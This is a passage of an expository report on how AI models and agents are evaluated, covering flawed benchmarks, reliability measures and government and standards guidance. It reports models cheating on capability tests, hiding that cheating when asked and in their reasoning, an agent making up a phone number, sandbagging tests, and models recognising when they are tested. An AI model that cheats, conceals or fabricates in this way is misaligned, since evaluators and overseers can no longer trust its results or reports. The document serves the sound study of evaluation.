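Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One of its success checks treated evidence that an agent had attempted a certain attack as proof that the attack had worked. Correcting the flaws removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. Trial runs also exposed a shortcut that let agents pass another check every time, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%. In this one example, the checklist exposed large errors before anyone disputed a published ranking.

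The advice to freeze the environment conflicts with part of the 2024 critique. Kapoor and colleagues wanted tests to include the changes real websites go through, because agents that depend on a fixed layout will fail in use. Freezing a site makes scores comparable from year to year but a worse guide to practical use. In OSWorld, the sites changed but the success checks did not, so scores became less comparable without becoming a better guide to practical use.

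### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from problems that people had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its change satisfies hidden tests without breaking anything that worked before. Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, and some descriptions were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed the review.

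The repaired benchmark still had both kinds of fault. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that incomplete tests accepted wrong fixes, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports the opposite error, in which tests reject correct fixes. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

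They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138 problems, which is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that the description left out. OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for a model, so these rates do not carry over to the other 362. If the 82 flawed problems cannot be solved legitimately, a legitimate score cannot go much above 84%, and the best models were already within a few points of that.

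OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that the questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model could reproduce details from, so the effect on their scores is unknown. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its benchmark page and runs only the 484 problems that it has validated on its systems.

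Newer tests change who or what judges an agent's work. In October 2026 Cognition, a company that makes AI coding software, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. By that standard, an unexpected function name may not matter, and a fix that passes every test can still fail if the code is poor. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in the company's comparison, so the test is far from saturated. OpenAI favored tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, as in GDPval, its test of professional work. This approach reduces the risk of contamination but costs far more.

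### One set of software for many agents

The 2024 critique called for a standard framework for testing agents. In October 2025, several of its contributors released one, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The framework runs different agents on different benchmarks through the same software, records every model call and adds up the cost. It cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. The team did 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000.

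The choice of scaffold had a large effect on the leaderboard's results. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with one called BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, so running every model on the same scaffold would have favoured one company. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing published research and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but the general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper.

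Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive model was among the agents with the highest accuracy for a given budget in only one of the nine benchmarks. Telling models to reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract overstates this by describing reasoning as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", because the 21 include cases where accuracy stayed the same.

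Shared software makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't fix invalid tasks. The leaderboard included τ-bench's airline tasks, and Zhu and colleagues had shown three months earlier that an agent could pass some of these by doing nothing. Some providers also replaced the model behind a name without notice. The team could not control this, so two runs with identical settings might have tested different systems.

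### Does the agent succeed every time?

An agent with 60% accuracy may always solve the same 60% of tasks, or it may have a 60% chance of solving each one. A user can learn which tasks to give the first kind of agent, but has to check everything the second kind does. To tell such agents apart, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four properties that engineers look for in aircraft, reactors and cars.

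Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that the agent always solves, or always fails, counts as 1, and a task that it solves half the time counts as 0. With five attempts per task, four successes give 0.36 and three give only 0.04.

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided the agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. The disturbances included instructions reworded as a hurried user might type them, renamed data fields, and tools that failed at random. To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, and compared its stated confidence with the results. For safety, they multiplied the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, and subtracted the product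 from 1. They left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide catastrophic harm that an agent does only 1% of the time.

They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, and accuracy rose steadily over that period. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but several lost accuracy when only the wording of the instructions changed. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at recognizing which of their answers were wrong. Users need that information to decide whether to check an answer. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

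The formula above is not quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. At 95% accuracy, consistency is at least 0.81. The measure is most informative near 50% accuracy, where consistency can take almost any value.

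The slow progress may partly reflect the settings. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models do not offer that option and ran on their defaults. Because more of the newer models are reasoning models, the extra randomness may have made the newer models look less consistent than they would under equal conditions.

Faulty marking also distorts measures of reliability. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy and made most agents look better at judging their own work. An agent that is confident in a correct answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The 26 remaining tasks are a weaker basis for comparing models than GAIA's 165.

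### Reading what the agent did

An agent's transcript, the full record of its reasoning and actions on a task, can show how to interpret a pass or a failure. In October 2025 AISI published a case study on the method, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. It gives several reasons not to rely on pass rates: they do not show how much better the agent could do with more engineering work, they can hide a software bug that stopped the agent from finishing, and they miss habits that appear across many tasks. AISI examined how an agent with a simple loop of reasoning and action behaved on cybersecurity tasks, and reported that this helped guard against mistaken claims about what agents can do.

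For the leaderboard project, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. On two of the benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks. Some of those instructions conflicted. One benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find it, while the scaffold's were to write something and set a flag. Some models explained why they were not answering, which counted as a wrong answer.

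Transcripts also showed that some scores were too high. In eight cases an agent had come across the benchmark's published answers. A scaffold supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the test, so the team threw out all its results from that scaffold. The scores also did not reflect how much harm a failure caused. An agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card gets the same zero as one that declines to answer.

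Cheating is a particular concern when a score is meant to show how dangerous a model is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used a purpose-built tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. In December 2025 it reported several cases in which models had successfully cheated on coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. These examples do not show how much cheating had raised scores overall.

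AISI measured how often models try. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating behaviour in all of its capability evaluations and analyses it in the cybersecurity ones. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Each of the five models made such attempts without being prompted to. The rates, which The Decoder lists in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, are out of 475 runs per model:

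| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could plausibly explain the gaps between the three OpenAI models, but not the gap between the top and bottom rows. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks how a developer trains a model matters a good deal. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

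These rates do not show how far scores were inflated, because an attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results, but nobody can count the cases that reviewers missed. The review also slows down testing, and sometimes it cannot correct for the effect of cheating on a result. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a reviewer catches a model cheating, the evaluator still does not know whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability.

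When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating as well. Bad task design can make things worse. AISI misconfigured one test so that it was impossible to solve, and a model's persistent attempts to get around the problem set off a security alert, though they did no damage.

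### Tests outside the laboratory

In May 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argued in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that even a well-built benchmark misses part of what agents can do. Developers can inflate a model's scores by training it on tasks much like the benchmark's. Scores can also be too low because an agent fails over something irrelevant, such as a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. The team proposed adding "open-world" evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task, usually in a live setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts study the record of the attempt instead of relying on a score.

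For their first trial, the researchers had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was meant to be easy. They wanted to see whether the agent could handle certificates, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, when it lost track of login details they had given it.

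The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. From the outcome and total cost alone, making such an app would have looked expensive.

Apple's approval was a weak test of quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing and a store page with visible formatting errors. The record also showed that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told the agent that this was a test and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they think this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

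One success is weak evidence of how often the agent would manage the task. With the uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, one success in one attempt gives a 95% interval from 16% to 99%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials are hard to repeat and cannot rank models. They recommend reporting success rates for a given budget where possible, along with the total cost, a record of every human intervention and the full logs. They also want evaluators to say beforehand what a success would prove. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well short of professional standards. It was unclear whether the experiment was meant to test the agents' speed or the quality of their product.

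Expert graders are expensive, and evaluators do not always use them even when a test calls for them. OpenAI designed GDPval for expert human graders, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model.

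## What did governments and standards bodies ask for?

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had to start testing models before anyone had agreed how to do it well. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published three months after the Bletchley summit, describes safety testing as a young science with "virtually no established standards of best practice". The institute therefore would not designate any system as safe. It gave companies feedback without vouching for its accuracy and left decisions about release to them.

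AISI planned to use sets of questions, red-teaming, tests of AI agents and human uplift studies. An uplift study compares what people can do with an AI model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as a search engine. The institute would look first at chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of developers' safeguards.

AISI's early work was uneven. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it examined whether a language model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. The firm's experts divided an attack into tasks and judged the model's performance on each, but nobody compared the results with what people could do without the model. The conclusion that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks was therefore expert opinion, not a measurement of uplift.

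AISI ran a better-designed test of bias. It described teenagers to a model and had the model recommend a career for each. For one who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. Only the parents' circumstances differed, and the recommendation could affect what the teenager went on to earn.

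AISI kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. Apollo Research recommended that red-teamers do the same. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the tests, even though repeatable methods were one of the things academics most wanted.

### Tests that match a route to harm

By October 2024 AISI had tested several models before their release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute wrote that the science was still "too nascent" for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe, but that they could check companies' claims, find weaknesses in safeguards and give governments early warning of new risks.

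AISI asked above all that every test correspond to a specific route to harm. A coding score means little for safety until someone has worked out how that skill would help in, say, an attack on critical infrastructure. AISI called this work risk modelling and argued that without it nobody could turn test results into a risk assessment.

Risk modelling changes how evaluators design a test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if a novice had written them, and evaluators might take them from recorded conversations with real novices. AISI had also found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not rule out help in another. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so evaluators need a harmless substitute and evidence that success on it indicates success on the dangerous task.

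Wallach and colleagues were asking test designers for something similar at about the same time, although they started from definitions and AISI started from threats. AISI also wanted to decide in advance which results would cross a danger threshold, which would answer the complaint that many safety tests were not tied to any decision. But detailed risk models often contain secret information about attackers, so outsiders may not be able to judge whether a government's threshold is sensible.

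Developers often gave AISI little time before a release, so it was trying out three tiers of testing, using the results of each tier to decide whether to go on to the next.

| Tier | Methods | Time needed | When AISI would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting | To identify possible concerns quickly |
| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks | When tier 1 suggests that a model is more capable than earlier ones in a worrying area |
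| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, possibly with uplift studies | Several weeks | After a large jump in capability or a worrying result in tier 2 |

The scheme saves money, but it depends on the first tier catching the models that need more testing. If tiers 1 and 2 each catch 90% of the models that ought to go further, only 81% of those models will reach tier 3, where AISI does its most thorough work. Anthropic's use of multiple-choice tests as a first screen had the same weakness. AISI's list of open scientific questions included how far a light test can stand in for a more thorough one.

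AISI preregistered its tests to maintain quality under time pressure. Before it received a model, staff wrote up the background, tasks, scoring and planned analysis, and drafted the report, including the kind of headline claims they expected to make. Senior researchers and outside advisers could then object early enough for staff to change the plan. The preregistration left out the final prompts and settings, which staff could tune only once they had the model, so they still had a good deal of discretion.

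AISI also asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model, which has not learned to refuse requests, as well as the version for public release. It asked for the ability to switch safeguards off, access to fine-tuning, the developer's own test results and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. It wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, so that the questions would not leak. To gain time, AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier model similar to the one due for release, but nobody had established how similar the two would have to be.

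### How the International Network dropped "safety" from its name

On 21 November 2024, bodies from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (2024) sets four priorities. Members would advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work towards common testing practices, develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and include countries at every stage of development. The commitments were loose. For example, members would run joint tests and share results "as appropriate".

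A year later the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In a press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government said the new focus reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

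MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the missing word in its headline, but the regulatory news service's summary gave only the official reason for the change. A sceptic might suspect a political motive, because two leading members had already made similar changes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with CAISI that June. None of the five aims for CAISI listed in a March 2026 slide presentation (NIST, 2026) mentions safety. They concern the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, its security, and competition with China.

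The same slides complicate that reading. They also describe CAISI's tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, so the United States was still looking for dangerous abilities after it changed the name. Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in the names of their institutes. The Network's choice of work is better evidence of its priorities than names are.

In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which the members agreed. Most resemble earlier demands from academics and safety organizations. The members agreed that evaluators should choose an objective before they start, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its expected performance in use, and describe each test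 separately, including the elicitation used. Checks such as transcript analysis should be routine even when money is short.

The other points were more directly relevant to governments. Policymakers should be able to understand the main findings without specialist knowledge. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system.

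The members also listed five open questions, the most important of which was whether evaluations should use risk models at all. In 2024 AISI had considered risk models essential for turning a test result into an assessment of risk. Some participants now pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, as when a tester runs a public benchmark to compare models. But this left the Network without agreement on the feature that most clearly separates a safety test from an ordinary benchmark.

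The other open questions were what evaluators should prioritize, how much they should disclose, how flexible their report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. By the Network's next technical meeting, in Seoul in July 2026, members had published answers to three of the five. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes them.

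France's institute recommends asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole system in a realistic setting and measure both the outcome and how the system reached it. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous material, such as question sets about weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. This "selective disclosure" is a reasonable compromise between AISI's early secrecy and the academics' demand for replication. It works less well for the most dangerous capabilities, because critics would need to see the questions being withheld.

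### What the Network's guidance covers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance document at the time of the Seoul meeting. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The Network advises them to score every model's answers the same way, but to let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. This advice partly settles the disagreement between Anthropic and Stanford over uniform prompts.

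It also gives rules for separating practice from testing. Evaluators should explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a test of that size would leave about 40 to 60 for the final score. If a model scored 80%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 to 12 points either way, compared with 6 points for the whole test. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. For a small benchmark, evaluators would do better to tune on different questions of the same kind, if they can find any.

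The Network warns in its guidance that deciding to automate a test can distort it, because evaluators may end up testing what a machine can easily score instead of what they meant to measure. It therefore wants them to consider deliberately whether automation suits their purpose.

The advice to define the concept precisely, separate its component skills and justify the choice of tasks closely follows the recommendations of Bean and colleagues, whose paper is in the bibliography. The bibliography also lists papers by Wallach, Weidinger, Zhu, Rabanser and their colleagues, but not Apollo's call for a science of evaluations or Miller's paper on error bars. The definition of preregistration repeats AISI's wording from 2024 almost exactly. Staff of AISI, which coordinates the Network, also helped write some of the academic papers.

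The guidance leaves out a great deal:

- how to build a new test, and how to interpret the results of any test
- tests of AI agents
- propensity tests
- human uplift studies
- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards
- assessments that need specialist expertise, and the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues proposed

For some of these, the Network refers readers to work on agents by METR, NIST, Rabanser and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, and to a RAND paper on uplift studies.

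This leaves mostly tests in which a model answers ready-made questions. These belong to the first tier of AISI's scheme, and AISI had warned in 2024 against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. The Network started there because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. Leaving out interpretation is harder to defend, because shared approaches to interpreting tests were one of the Network's original priorities, and a government that receives a score needs to know what it implies. After the Seoul meeting, the members planned to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

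### NIST's draft and its critics

The Network built its guidance on a longer American document, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, buy or test AI systems, and following it is voluntary.

The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. In the first, evaluators define their objective and choose benchmarks that suit it. They may want to measure a model's typical behaviour or, for a serious risk, its best or worst behaviour. They also have to consider whether the questions were in the model's training data.

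The second stage is designing and running the test. Four principles guide the design: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, costs should stay under control, and evaluators should optimize the model's performance (NIST's term for elicitation) where the objective calls for it. Evaluators then track the results and look for bugs.

In the third stage, evaluators analyse and report their results. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more detail. NIST warns that statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and of the conditions in which an agent works. It says evaluators should share details of the test, consider publishing results for individual questions, and qualify their claims. It classes the release of transcripts as an "emerging" practice.

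CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the only public ones are those that commenters released themselves. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers who had proposed twelve measures of agent reliability argued that the draft focused too much on accuracy. They wanted reliability to be a separate objective and a fifth principle of test design. Under their proposal, evaluators would measure reliability with the group's methods, and no one would present a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably.

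NIST's own risk framework supports part of their case. It treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI and uses the definition of reliability in ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international standard. The standard defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. This is a property of the AI system, whereas reliability in psychometrics is a property of the test, so an evaluator can use a reliable test to measure an unreliable system.

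The Princeton group also wanted claims to distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that work alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone. This is probably the group's most useful suggestion, because it requires no new measurements. The others would multiply the cost of testing, and the group was recommending its own methods.

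A coalition of 18 civil-rights and other civil-society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), raised a different complaint in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had used the draft to test for racial bias in language models that recommended homes to buyers. According to the letter, the trial showed that the most consequential decisions come in the first stage, because a well-run test can still miss discrimination if evaluators do not set out to look for it.

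The coalition wanted evaluators in areas such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice to test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a system gives different answers to otherwise identical requests from people in different protected groups. AISI's career test used this kind of comparison for social class. Disparate impact means the results are worse for some groups even if the system treats each request alike. The coalition also asked NIST to support public benchmarks for these areas, recommend monitoring after release and say what evaluators should do when they find harm.

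In NFHA's trial, people who checked the raw data by hand found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also found that the whole test would break if a company withdrew a model used as a grader, so it recommended a written plan for replacing the grader.

NIST may be reluctant to act on the discrimination proposals because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Voluntary guidance also cannot "require" anything of evaluators, as several of the proposals would.

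As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version of NIST AI 800-2. The Network's July guidance cites the January draft and relies on it at almost every step, so evaluators abroad are building on a text that NIST may still change.

NIST has started to cover one of the subjects the Network left out. On 24 November it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice asking for comments by 22 February 2027 on another draft. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition.

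### Blind tests and made-to-measure tests

In July 2026 NIST also launched its own series of tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which uses data that the models' developers have not seen. People who contribute data must supply an original, non-public dataset and a meaningful task. Developers submit their models, which are all tested on the same data and scored by the same rules. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, the first tests were due in August and involved analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

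Blind data directly addresses contamination, provided that it stays private between rounds of testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes four phases of the programme, the first limited to a few outside models and tasks, and reports that NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results. Participation is voluntary, and testing image analysis provides little evidence about the dangerous capabilities that safety policies depend on.

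Those tests take place under separate agreements between CAISI and developers. According to NIST's March slides, such agreements give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and let it try to break the models' safeguards without violating the terms of service. In May the Commerce Department announced a renegotiated arrangement with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that lets each organization design an assessment for its own purposes instead of using a common test. An organization starts from its goals, chooses "events" and tools to test the system, and combines the data into measurements of the concepts it cares about. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, lists the four stages as "articulate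 and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate".

The method resembles Wallach and colleagues' advice to define a concept before building an instrument to measure it, and it covers every kind of AI, including agents. A hospital and a bank could each use it to find out what they need to know, but they could not compare their results. A company that designs its own assessment can also leave out anything it doesn't want to find. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

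### Which rules are binding?

The guidance from NIST and the Network is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The duty took effect in August 2025. From August 2026, the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

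The Act does not specify those protocols, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives some detail. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model's behaviour and not a fault in the test. τ-bench lacked it on the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified.

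Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Others, such as Meta, have the same duties but must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The three requirements in Appendix 3 are the clearest available account of what the Commission will accept, though they are not themselves law.

These requirements will be hard to enforce strictly. An official can check reproducibility by having someone rerun the test, but external validity is much harder to show, especially for weapons, because nobody can let people try to build one and compare the outcome with the test score. The Commission will probably have to judge whether a company's argument is plausible, much as AISI judges whether a harmless substitute is a fair one. Companies send the full account of their tests to the Commission's AI Office but don't have to publish all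 of it, so outside researchers may never see the evidence.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, which mainly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model of this size, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

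SB 53 sets no minimum quality for tests, so a developer could comply by running a weak one and describing it accurately. However, the framework must also explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A final version of NIST AI 800-2 could therefore gain some force, since a large developer that ignored it would have to explain its approach in public. The EU's reference to the "state of the art" could have a similar effect, so in both places the quality of legally required tests depends on voluntary documents.

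International standards are at an earlier stage. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organizations, publish standards that are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company meets it, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not the safety of a particular model. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers how to measure the performance of classifiers, which are easier to score than chatbots because each item has a correct label. The committee that wrote these standards is also writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems.

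To speed this work up, NIST writes "zero drafts", early texts that it revises with public comments and then plans to submit to standards bodies. One of these, on testing and evaluation, still existed only as an outline by March 2026. In it, NIST proposes that organizations start from their objectives, derive requirements from them and then select methods, while recognizing that some things are testable in theory but not in practice.

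The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents breached several companies. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a broader set of voluntary commitments.

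On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors up to a month before they know what the auditors will check.

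## Which measurement problems grew after the first calls?

Apollo Research's January 2024 call for a science of evaluations suggested reporting how much computation it took to draw out a behaviour. It did not discuss models that recognize when they are being tested, agents that do damage during tests, or outside scrutiny of training. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a model might behave well only during tests, but this was still mostly a concern about future systems. By late 2026, all of these problems affected how much people could rely on published results.

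### Does the model know it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an early case, Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, came across an out-of-place fact about pizza toppings and suspected that someone had inserted it as a joke or to check its attention. *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025), a research note from Apollo Research, provided more systematic evidence from five tests of scheming. Four gave the model a chance to act secretly against its developer or user, for instance by switching off monitoring. The fifth tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model took a ten-question exam and found a document warning that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it did too well.

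Apollo measured awareness of being tested in two ways. A second model read Claude's written reasoning and extracted any passage that mentioned a test. In one version of the sandbagging exam, Claude mentioned a test in up to 33% of runs. Apollo also showed models a finished transcript and asked why the conversation had taken place. Sonnet 3.7 usually recognized the four subversion tests as tests of alignment, although the answers varied with the format of the transcript.

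The 33% is a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test avoids this problem, but it raises a question the model might not have considered while working. A model can also recognize a test without understanding its purpose. Apollo found no run in which Claude's reasoning identified the purpose of the subversion tests, but Claude often understood exactly what the sandbagging exam was meant to measure.

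More models then began to recognize when they were being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that evaluators at Anthropic, AISI and Apollo all found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests much more often than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported a finding by the laboratory Neo Research that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among those models.

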